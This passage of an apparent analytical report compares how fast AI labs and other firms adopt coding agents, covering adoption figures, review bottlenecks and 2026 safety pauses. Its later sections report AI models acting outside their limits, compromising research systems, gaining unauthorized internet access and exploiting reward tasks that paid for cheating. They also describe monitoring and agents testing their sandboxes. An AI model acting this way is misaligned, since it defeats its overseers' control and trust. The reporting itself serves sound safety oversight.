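Someone still has to decide what the right answer is. If an agent writes tests for the payroll company's overtime calculation by running the existing program, the tests will treat the rounding error as correct unless someone who knows the pay rules notices it. The cloud and DevOps record therefore overstates how long it takes to write the code, but is more accurate about how long it takes to make the decisions.

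Companies that have already converted to cloud and DevOps have another advantage. According to Google's *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development*, the greatest returns on AI come from good internal platforms, clear workflows and teams with shared goals. Without these, the gains stay local and are often lost later in the process. A lab with reliable tests and an automated pipeline has already done some of the reorganizing that agents require, while a firm that still tests by hand may have to make the earlier conversion and reorganize for agents at the same time.

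### Who does the work and who checks it

Dropbox's move changed little outside its storage team, but agents affect everyone who writes or reads code. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), 42 of 57 practitioners reported that AI assistants had transformed their development process. They described changes in their own work, such as less repetitive coding and more time for design, and each could make these changes without anyone else's consent.

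Raymond and Dillon found that a year after the contract review, firms that adopted Copilot because of it were hiring about 29 percent fewer technical staff per quarter. They hired roughly 40 percent fewer junior software engineers. They hired as many experienced engineers as before, but those recruits had about 1.3 more years of potential experience. Departures did not change meaningfully.

So part of the adjustment can happen within a year, which is quick by DevOps standards. But hiring fewer juniors is one of the easier changes a firm can make because it takes nothing away from current staff, whereas giving an agent the right to approve code reduces their authority. The study also ended in mid-2025 and covered a tool that mainly suggested code and answered questions, so agents that do more of the work could change jobs more.

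Checking code seems to be lagging behind writing it. Harvey reports that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often makes that software less stable. The cloud record is too optimistic a guide for labs on this point. The DevOps record is a closer match because DevOps also changed who was responsible for faults. But reviewers at firms adopting DevOps were still reading code that colleagues had written and could explain.

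### Errors that are hard to foresee

A rented server mostly fails in familiar ways, by stopping, slowing down or running out of space, and engineers can prepare by keeping a second one ready. An AI agent, however, can return code that runs and passes the tests but does the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, concludes that tests before release can't anticipate every way an AI system may fail, and that nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurances that such systems will complete tasks correctly.

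A company can still learn an agent's error rate from experience, but rare errors take many observations. If one change in 1,000 contains a serious fault, the chance of seeing no fault in 3,000 changes is about 5 percent (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). A team would therefore need about 3,000 faultless changes to be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. At 100 changes a week, that takes 30 weeks, and a new model may arrive before then, which would restart the count.

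A lab that makes 3,000 such changes a week would need only one week, plus however long hidden faults take to surface. Heavy use therefore lets a lab learn faster than a small firm can. But the calculation assumes the changes are alike, and a good record on web pages is weak evidence of how a tool will do on the code that trains a model. The cloud and DevOps precedents are too optimistic here, though less so for labs than for most firms.

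### Old habits

Habits of review and planning slowed the DevOps conversions, and agents don't remove those habits. At Microsoft, engineers who had used the older version of Copilot inside their code editors were more likely to try the new agent, but had 12 to 15 percent lower odds of sticking with it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest these engineers had a familiar tool to fall back on. Length of service made almost no difference, so the cause seems to be habits with a particular tool rather than long-serving staff resisting change.

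A planning habit is harder to drop because the whole team shares it. If a team allows two weeks for each experiment because the code used to take that long, a member who finishes in three days will still wait for the next planning meeting. The DevOps record is a fair guide to this problem, and nothing in how agents work suggests labs will avoid it.

### Firms that start with a practice and firms that convert

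The best-known migrations involve large, old systems, which makes cloud adoption look slow. Suppose eight of ten companies start in the cloud and the other two spend five years moving there. The average delay is one year, but only the two that moved have a migration to write about, so published accounts will suggest that adoption takes five years. Failed moves also tend to go unpublished, which makes adoption look faster.

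The same division exists for agents. Robbes and colleagues found traces of them in 72 percent of about 12,800 projects created after late August 2025, nearly three times the share among older projects. Many of the new projects are themselves about AI agents, and some would probably not exist if an agent had not written much of their code, so part of the gap has little to do with how easy it is to start afresh.

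OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so both could start with the cloud and continuous delivery. They adopted coding agents only after they were established, although with far less old software than a bank has. They are also no longer small companies with few users. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week.

The closest precedent is probably Facebook in 2016, which was already large and had always released quickly. Its overhaul still took a year, partly because it had to check each step against live traffic. A lab has the same problem with its products. But its research code has no outside users, so the lab can let agents make mistakes in small experiments and lose only some computing time.

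A lab's size may also make its use of AI tools look further along than it is. Among the older GitHub projects, those with more contributors were more likely to contain agent files. But among projects that used agents, those with more contributors were less likely to use them heavily, meaning that agents helped with over a fifth of the saved changes. One person can add a configuration file to a project with seventy contributors even if the others don't change how they work.

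### Comparing the speeds

Bengio and colleagues write that coding assistants achieved widespread adoption among software developers within one to four years of release. That figure isn't comparable to Spotify's two to four years for the cloud or Netflix's six to nine, because it measures how long it took for many people to start using a tool, while the other two measure how long a company took to finish a conversion.

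| Measure | What happened | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Coding assistants became widespread among developers | 1 to 4 years from release |
| Use | 62% of Raymond and Dillon's large firms adopted Copilot | 2½ years from its business launch |
| Use | Half of EU firms paid for some cloud service | About 19 years from Amazon's launch |
| Conversion | Spotify and Netflix moved to the cloud | 2 to 4 and 6 to 9 years |
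| Conversion | LinkedIn changed to continuous delivery | 2 to 5 years from its start |
| Conversion | Microsoft's Developer Division adopted DevOps | 7 to 10 years, with preparation |
| Conversion | A company reorganized around coding agents | No figure |

Measured by use, AI tools have spread several times faster than the cloud did. The real difference is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the firms in the Copilot study were large and already GitHub customers, while the EU figure includes firms with ten employees. The range of one to four years is also imprecise, because it is based on a survey about how usable programmers find the assistants, and the safety report doesn't specify how much use counts as widespread. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* gives a more definite figure, also for use, that over half of the professional developers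 on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, say they use AI tools regularly.

Google's surveys come closest to providing evidence on results. Google Cloud reports that teams that used AI more delivered more software in 2025, but not in 2024, and interprets this as a sign that people and teams are learning. The tools also improved that year, so teams may have delivered more without reorganizing anything.

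The cloud and DevOps cases show that software skill alone doesn't remove the adjustment lag. Netflix, LinkedIn and Microsoft had excellent programmers and still needed years to adjust. Even if these companies were unusual, a few clear cases are enough to refute a general claim.

The cloud and DevOps cases can't establish how long the lag is for AI tools. Labs avoid the migration and can have agents write much of the missing software, but they have to find new ways of checking work, and nobody has measured how much time these differences save or add. The DevOps conversions are a better guide than the cloud moves, and Facebook's one year is a more reasonable first guess for a lab than Microsoft's ten. That guess is still based on one company that made a smaller change, and the true figure could easily be several times as long.

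## How fast AI tools spread inside labs and inside other firms

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's AI system, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, reached a similar share a month later, according to its post *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. By these figures, a lab is only months ahead of a fast software company. It is much further ahead of the rest of the economy, since fewer than one in five American firms used AI at all at the start of 2026.

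Most figures like these come from companies describing their own AI use, and they measure different things. In April 2026, Honeycomb could have accurately reported that 95 percent of its engineers used AI, that AI had a part in at least 63 percent of its merged changes, or that at least 75 percent of its new lines of code came from AI. Comparing two companies' figures means little unless both measure roughly the same thing.

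### Use at Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analyzed 200,000 records of sessions with its agent Claude Code from February and August of that year (Anthropic, 2025, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*). Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work, up from 28 percent a year earlier.

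How often respondents used Claude depended on the task. While 55 percent used it daily to find and fix errors, only 37 percent used it daily to build new features. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to it. In the summer of 2025, then, Claude helped with most of the work, but people still did or supervised nearly all of it.

The sample probably leaned toward enthusiasts. Sixty-eight people volunteered through internal chat channels, and the other 64 were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly, a response rate of 31 percent. Nobody answered anonymously. If those 64 used Claude in 59 percent of their work and the 143 who didn't reply used it in 40 percent, the average for all 207 would be 46 percent. The figure for 2024 is even less reliable, because respondents had to remember how they had worked a year before.

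The session records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, show that Claude Code worked with less human input between February and August 2025. The longest run of actions it took without human input in a session rose from an average of about 10 to 21, and the average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of sessions spent on new features rose from 14 to 37 percent. These samples show how the mix of work changed but not how much the total grew.

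Anthropic's figure of more than 80 percent for May 2026 is the share of lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from programs that generate code automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reports that Claude's share of merged code had also passed 90 percent by November 2026.

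That measure has little room left to rise, and it doesn't show who decides how to do the work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to showing this. It sorts the company's AI research and development into six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a job under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. More than 90 percent of the work is now at that level or above. At the next level, AI "leads" the work under human supervision. The share of work at this level rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

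Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the ratings may be biased in Claude's favor. However, if the same model rated both months by the same rules, a constant bias would also have raised February's figure, which was below 1 percent. Bias could explain part of the rise only if it grew between the two months, for example because newer agents wrote more confident accounts of what they had done.

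### Use at OpenAI

OpenAI's engineers took roughly half a year to make the company's own agent, Codex, their main AI tool. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the first few months after Codex's release, through August 2025, staff still mostly used ChatGPT, and the average employee spent less than 10 percent of their tokens on Codex. By December, the average engineer had moved most of their use to Codex. The half-year estimate assumes that Codex had been out for three months by the end of August.

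Lawyers, finance staff and recruiters crossed the halfway mark around April 2026. They started later than the engineers but switched much faster. By June, Codex was producing 99.8 percent of AI-generated tokens inside OpenAI.

Agents' share of tokens overstates how much work has moved to them, because an agent produces far more text per request than a chatbot. If an employee asks a chatbot 100 questions that return 1,000 tokens each, then gives an agent 10 tasks that take 100,000 tokens each, the agent accounts for 91 percent of the tokens but 9 percent of the requests.

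OpenAI's growth figures for other companies can mislead in a similar way. From August 2025 to June 2026, the number of weekly Codex users who weren't software developers rose 189-fold at customer organizations and 12-fold inside OpenAI. OpenAI began with many more such users, so the difference doesn't mean that customers were catching up. A company with 10,000 employees that goes from one user to 189 has still reached less than 2 percent of its staff.

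OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, with use measured at the prices outside customers pay. The software developer Simon Willison read the median off OpenAI's chart as close to zero through February, about $150 a day in June and about $600 a day by late August. A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the median at $2,400 a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. The top tenth of researchers by use each used at least $23,000 a day.

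These amounts show when use became heavy, not when it began. Someone who spends $10 a day could be a regular user but would barely show on a chart that runs to $700. Switching to a more expensive model also raises spending, even if people use it for the same work.

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run, in agent workdays of eight hours each. Four agents that each run for ten hours make five agent workdays, regardless of what they achieve. In mid-August its research organization used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June.

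The November figure is 5.7, but accounts of it differ. Pistillo and colleagues describe it as agent workdays per human workday, which would make it directly comparable with the earlier figure of 3.1. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes it as agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, which would make the comparable figure about 8 for people who work five days out of seven. Running time therefore grew by a factor of 1.8 to 2.6 in about two months.

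### Honeycomb and other software companies

Honeycomb's engineers began trying Claude Code in April 2025, and the company divides what followed into three phases.

In the first period, which lasted until September, one or two more engineers started using the agent each month. AI's share of new lines of code reached about 18 percent in June, then fell to 8 percent by October. Engineers had tried the agent and decided it wasn't yet worth the trouble. The share fell even though the founders had written to all staff in mid-August, asking each person to aim to double their productivity within a year.

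The second phase began in October, when Anthropic improved the software around the model. Seven engineers started using Claude Code that month and, after a pause, eight more started in January. AI's share of new lines of code rose back to 18 percent.

The third phase began in February 2026, within about a week of the release of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. AI's share of new lines of code rose to 46 percent that month, 65 percent in March, 75 percent in April and at least 82.6 percent in June. Between January and March, the number of people using Claude Code rose only from 59 to 64, but monthly sessions per person rose from 21 to 70. Total monthly sessions rose from about 1,240 to about 4,480, and nearly all of the increase came from people who already had the tool and had started to let it work unattended for longer. A survey that measured only whether engineers used AI would have missed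 almost all of this increase.

Honeycomb has good reason to call its shares of AI-written code minimums. One of its heaviest AI users had turned off the label that marks such code, so the count left out all of that person's work. But the method seems to count every line of a labeled change, so it also counts some lines that people typed as AI-written.

Honeycomb's engineers merged about 74 changes a day on the busiest weekdays in April 2026, up from about 30 in early 2025. The median engineer's rate rose by about 45 percent after February, and the most productive engineers' rates rose by much more. Incidents also rose, from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026. Honeycomb credits its earlier investment in continuous delivery, fast tests and feature flags with keeping those incidents small.

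It is hard to say why use jumped when it did. Honeycomb's founders had also moved engineers to new projects in January, and the company doesn't think any one cause explains the increase. Intercom, a larger company that sells customer-service software, told Honeycomb that its use had jumped in the same month. Some Intercom engineers credited the new model, but they couldn't separate its effect from that of management's push for AI.

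Honeycomb is not typical and doesn't claim to be. It cites a study of about 400 companies by DX, which sells software for measuring developers' work. In that study, AI use rose by 65 percent, but the number of merged changes rose by only about 8 percent. Google may be more representative of large, established software companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI generates half of its new code.

People who take up coding agents tend to use them a lot. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This average excludes everyone who tried it and stopped, as some of Honeycomb's engineers did in 2025.

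### Banks, factories and small businesses

The best data on American firms come from the Census Bureau, which added questions about AI to its regular business survey. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that 18 percent of firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Use was highest among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, at 50 to 60 percent.

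Among firms that had adopted AI, 57 percent used it in just three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Only 41 percent used it in information technology, or about 7 percent of all firms.

British surveys also show that large firms are more likely to use AI. In Poquiz and Nguyen's *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?* (2026), the share of firms using AI rose from under 20 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2025 among those with at least 250 employees, and reached 26 percent among those with fewer than 50. As in the cloud surveys, part of that gap may come from how large firms are counted.

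Poquiz and Nguyen also found that firms with better management practices, such as tracking targets and promoting on merit, were more likely to use AI in 2023. Firms that used AI were no more productive than the rest. Because the data are from a single year, they can't show whether good management leads firms to adopt AI or whether something else explains both.

Engineers at a lab are best compared with programmers at other firms, and firm-wide figures are a poor measure of how much those programmers use AI. DX's *Who leads in AI adoption* covers 56,733 developers from March to September 2025. A larger share of developers used AI tools daily or weekly in traditional industries, such as banking, healthcare and manufacturing, than at big technology companies. Among weekly or monthly users, those in traditional industries also saved about an hour more a week. DX thinks that regulation forced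 these firms to plan their rollouts, and that the planning made the rollouts more successful.

DX has a commercial interest in the subject, and it sampled its own customers. As a reader pointed out under the article, a cautious bank that buys DX's product probably already has an organized program for AI tools. Banks without such a program aren't in the data. Still, the result counts against the idea that technical companies always adopt tools first. Big technology companies did merge more code per developer, but they also did so before AI.

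### The figures in order of date

| Date | Who | Measure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aug 2024 | Anthropic's technical staff | Used Claude in 28% of their work | Staff's memory a year later (Anthropic) |
| Aug 2025 | Anthropic's technical staff | Used Claude in 59% of their work | Staff survey (Anthropic) |
| Oct 2025 | Honeycomb | AI wrote 8% of new lines | Company's code records (Honeycomb) |
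| Dec 2025 | OpenAI's engineers | Codex made up most of their use of OpenAI products | Company's usage logs (OpenAI) |
| Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | US firms | 18% used AI in at least one function | Government survey (Bonney and colleagues) |
| Mar 2026 | Honeycomb | AI wrote 65% of new lines | Company's code records (Honeycomb) |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude wrote over 80% of merged lines | Company's code records (Anthropic) |
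| June 2026 | Honeycomb | AI wrote at least 82.6% of new lines | Company's code records (Honeycomb) |
| Mid-Aug 2026 | OpenAI's research staff | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | Company's usage logs (OpenAI) |
| Aug 2026 | Anthropic | AI "led" 26% of AI research and development | Ratings by Anthropic's models (Pistillo and colleagues) |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic | Claude wrote over 90% of merged code | Company's figure (Pistillo and colleagues) |

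Only the Census figure comes from someone who neither makes nor sells AI tools and was not measuring their own company.

### Signs of reorganization

There is some evidence that the labs have reorganized as well, though it comes mostly from single teams.

The accounts from Anthropic come from the team that builds Claude Code. Fung (2026), who directs the team's engineering, argues in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that software companies designed their planning around the high cost of engineers' time. Her team changed its processes and structure once agents did most of the coding. Wolff, giving an engineer's view of the same product in *Engineering at AI Speed*, writes that design decisions have replaced coding as the slow part, so the team relies on using its own product and quickly withdrawing features that don't work.

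This team is close to the most favorable case, because it builds the tool it uses. Its experience does not show whether the people who train Anthropic's largest models have reorganized as much.

Anthropic now uses an automated reviewer across the company to check proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. People still review code, and the company describes human review as a new bottleneck.

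At OpenAI the visible changes are smaller. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failed experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their questions to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions and now uses the time to improve its systems. This is a reorganization of people's daily work, but the team could make it without asking anyone else to give up authority.

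By April 2026, Intercom was letting AI approve 19.2 percent of its code changes with no human reviewer. It had set up a team to build the necessary tools, and before expanding the practice it asked its auditors whether an AI's approval would leave the same evidence as a person's. Honeycomb reports that Intercom later had to undo 0.53 percent of AI-written changes to its servers' code, compared with 5.39 percent of those that people wrote, but notes that this may be because people get the harder changes.

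Since April 2026, Honeycomb has had an agent that writes changes unattended once an engineer assigns it a task, though the company doesn't let AI approve anything by itself. In four weeks of June, engineers merged 70 of the agent's changes, 8.4 percent of the total.

Intercom, a software company, was automatically approving a fifth of its code changes about fourteen months after the public release of Claude Code. That is close to the year Facebook needed to overhaul its releases, although most of Intercom's changes still went to a human reviewer. Anthropic still had people reviewing code at the time. On this evidence, the labs have no clear lead over the fastest software companies in reorganizing their work.

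### How large the lead is

Measured from the start of adoption, Honeycomb, a software company, was about as fast as Anthropic. These two firms allow the closest comparison because both count the lines of merged code that they can trace to AI. Anthropic went from a few percent in February 2025 to over 80 percent by May 2026, in at most fifteen months. Honeycomb reached 82.6 percent in June 2026, fourteen months after its engineers' first experiments in April 2025.

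Anthropic's lead over Honeycomb was larger earlier on. If Anthropic's share had started at 3 percent and risen in a straight line to 80 percent, it would have passed 18 percent around May 2025, eight months before Honeycomb returned to that level in January 2026. It would have passed 65 percent in February 2026, one month before Honeycomb. The real path was surely less even, but Anthropic's lead must have shrunk quickly in early 2026, because Honeycomb's share more than tripled in two months.

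The lead appears longer in the survey. Anthropic's staff used Claude in 59 percent of their work in August 2025, and Honeycomb's share of AI-written lines of code passed 59 percent seven months later, in March 2026. This comparison overstates the gap because asking Claude to explain code counts as using it but adds no lines.

OpenAI's lead looks smaller. Its engineers had moved most of their AI use to Codex by December 2025, about two months before Honeycomb's jump. OpenAI's median researcher was still a modest user at that point and became a heavy user only in the summer, after Honeycomb's engineers had.

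Some of the labs' lead comes only from getting new models earlier. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview before its release, and the company reports results from that period separately. Honeycomb's engineers can't use a new model until it is on sale, but they have typically moved most of their AI-written changes to each new Opus model within about a month.

Measuring the share of code written by AI also makes other firms seem to catch up with the labs, because the share cannot exceed 100 percent. A lab at 90 percent may still be extending its lead in how much it lets agents decide. Claude led 26 percent of work in August 2026, which may reflect such an advantage, but Honeycomb and Intercom publish no comparable figures.

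The lead over a typical software company is probably longer. When Anthropic gave Claude Code to all its engineers, the number of changes each merged per day rose by 67 percent, a result it had published by December 2025. In July 2026, Honeycomb was still citing DX's average gain of about 8 percent. If that average was up to date, the typical company was at least seven months behind and had yet to achieve most of Anthropic's gain. Some companies may never match it because their tests or code review can't handle more code.

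Ordinary firms outside software trail the labs by years. Firms in the Census survey expected the share using AI to reach 22 percent within six months. If the share kept rising by four points every six months, it would not reach half of all firms until around the end of 2029, even counting any use of AI. Growth could well speed up before then. But many of these firms employ no programmers and have little use for a coding agent, so the comparison with a lab reflects the kind of work they do more than how quickly they adjust. Programmers at banks are a fairer comparison, and in DX's data for 2025 they used AI at least as regularly as programmers at big technology companies.

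## What holds back AI tools inside the labs

By the summer of 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code and OpenAI's researchers were using agents throughout the day. People still had to check much of what the agents produced, and both labs sometimes restricted their strongest models for safety reasons. Every software company that uses agents has to check what they produce, but safety restrictions mainly affect the companies that build the models.

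### How faster writing lengthens the wait for review

Suppose a team's reviewers can read 50 code changes a day. If changes arrive at random and some take longer to read than others, the standard formula for a simple queue gives the average time, in working days, from submission to the end of review:

average time = 1 / (changes reviewers can read per day − changes submitted per day)

With 40 submissions a day, a change takes a tenth of a working day, or 48 minutes, to get through review. If agents raise submissions by 20 percent, to 48 a day, it takes five times as long, or half a working day. At 60 a day, the queue keeps growing by ten changes a day, and after 20 working days the reviewers are four days behind. The team then has to find more reviewers, check less or let software do some of the checking.

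### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studies this problem at an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told several hundred engineers to use AI to double the number of merged code changes per engineer within twelve months. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

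The company reached its target in the tenth month, when proposed changes per active developer were 2.09 times their early 2025 level. The company's own measure, which counts merged changes and includes engineers who produced none, rose 2.31-fold.

Output barely changed when the order went out. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each person's output before and after, and subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its old level after three months and twice that level after nine.

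The size of AI's effect is less certain. The researchers' main estimate, which controls for anything that affected the whole company in a given month, is a gain of 46 percent at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods gave 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Some of the measured gain may also reflect productive developers using more AI.

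The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical change grew. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Review changed much more than the engineers' hours did:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
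| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of changes that no second person looked at rose from 11 to 32 percent. Because the total also roughly tripled, the number of such changes rose about ninefold.

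AI-written changes also took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging than the same developer's other changes, after adjusting for the size of the change. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. This is somewhat reassuring, but the measure excludes faults that nobody has found yet or that engineers fix without reversing the change.

The researchers call their results an upper bound because the company was an unusually favorable place for AI. It didn't limit spending on AI tools, encouraged experiments and had many new code repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

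Frontier labs share many of these advantages, so the ten months are a useful guide to how long a lab might take to double its engineers' code output. Full adjustment would take longer, because when the company reached its target, careful review was still slower than before and nobody had measured how much the extra code was worth.

### Checking inside the labs

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful research tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours. The figure covers the previous six months and leaves out failed tasks, which probably took up people's time too.

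An intervention may be a one-line correction, so the figure is a poor measure of how many hours people spent. But even a short correction can cause a long delay if nobody is there to make it. An agent that starts at 6 p.m. and needs an answer at 9 p.m. loses twelve hours if the researcher next looks at 9 a.m.

Google is mostly an ordinary software-native firm. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, analyzed 1,110 written answers from its engineers in the third quarter of 2025 about how AI tools had changed their work. Engineers mentioned both faster work and the burden of checking AI's output in all ten of the uses the analysis covers, from writing code to learning.

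Baolin and Harvey call this burden a "verification tax". An author can produce a huge change quickly, but the reviewer still has to read every line. They also write that an engineer can now build a prototype almost at once, but handling rare cases and connecting it to Google's internal systems can take more effort than building the whole product by hand. The answers show which problems engineers noticed but not how many hours they lost, and all of the answers predate the better agents of 2026.

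Baolin and Harvey recommend keeping code changes small and giving the AI's criticism to the author before a reviewer sees the code. But at the company with the doubling target, the typical change nearly doubled in length.

AI developers also seem to review less when they automate more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of merged changes that showed no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor is given equal weight, so a few prolific people may account for it. The rate fell below 30 percent among a group the paper calls "fleet operators", though this group's rate was only about 50 percent before coding agents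 arrived.

Agents' code doesn't always wait longer to be merged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from all five agents it studied were merged faster on average than people's, although changes from four of them drew more comments. The paper suggests that engineers may give Codex, whose changes were merged fastest, simpler and better-defined tasks. The study of the doubling target is better evidence on whether agents' code waits longer, because it compares changes by the same developer in the same month. Still, a lab can avoid some of the wait by choosing carefully which tasks it gives agents.

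The clearest case of checking falling behind inside a lab comes from reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by spring the company was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them. Some tasks rewarded the model for cheating. Software flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to judge each flag.

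In April Anthropic froze all changes to these tasks for about a month. It rebuilt the software, wrote a common specification and made every repaired task pass a new review. Over 10 percent of the tasks had problems. Anthropic partly blames messy code that had built up over time, so even a company founded in 2021 had old software to clear away. A month is fast for such an overhaul, but the overhaul didn't end the problem, because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

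### When the labs limited their own models in 2026

The labs also restricted how they trained or used their own strongest models on several occasions:

- Disclosed on 20 July: OpenAI had given some staff a model that could work alone for very long periods, then withdrew it when it acted outside its limits. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's tests had missed these faults. Limited access had resumed several weeks before the disclosure.
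- April: Besides freezing its practice tasks, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for this work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the transfer together with the company's response to incidents in July, but Anthropic dates it to months before them.
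- From 20 July: OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research systems and shut down a service it used for training, then reopened it with restrictions. It also paused RL on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August.
- August: Anthropic paused its riskier RL tasks for several weeks. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some tasks were still waiting for a person to review them.
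- 7 August: OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra, a model it had not yet released, wherever that work did not meet new security rules (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Many uses were still on hold on 18 August.
- 20 September: OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that RL and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI has barred internet access.
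- 30 November: Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety work.

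Several of these measures stopped model training at the labs but let researchers keep their coding agents. Others, including the withdrawal of OpenAI's long-running model, the rules for Astra and the September pause, removed or restricted a tool. Part of the 62 percent rise in OpenAI's median agent use from September to October may therefore be a recovery from the pause.

Researchers couldn't use the best model for all their work, but they could usually switch to others. In the week after 7 August, the computing power OpenAI gave to RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research.

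OpenAI's two dated pauses total 25 days, or about 7 percent of a year, which is short compared with the years software companies took to adopt DevOps. A wait that applies to every new model could take up more time in total. If a lab trains a new model every two months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of research for almost a quarter of the time. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Dario Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. With a wait that long and a new model every two months, researchers would almost always be using an older model.

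Safety monitoring still takes computing power and staff time after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. It also adds to the checking that people already have to do, because serious alarms go to staff, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

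### Using a tool before its faults are known

Labs get new models first, so they are the first to run into their faults. OpenAI found the faults in its long-running model only by letting staff use it. Anthropic reports that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior as severe as it saw in the summer incidents. An ordinary firm that waits for the public release avoids much of this trouble.

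Suppose a lab gets a model in January and needs six months to reorganize around it, but loses another six weeks to safety restrictions. It finishes in mid-August. A customer that gets the repaired model in April and also needs six months finishes in October. The lab's adjustment lag is longer, but it still finishes first, with its lead cut from three months to a month and a half.

The lab may recover some of that time on the next model by reusing its monitoring and safer research systems. Its agents can also help with repairs. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found before resuming training (OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*). This supports the idea that AI tools can speed up their own introduction, at least where someone can test whether a repair worked.

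Customers don't escape every delay either. When Anthropic pauses the release of new models, ordinary firms have to wait for them too.

### Whether competition overcomes these limits

The labs paused despite competition. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause OpenAI announced in August as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI paused again a month later. Anthropic announced its November delays less than two weeks after its shares began trading, even though Amodei called such delays costly.

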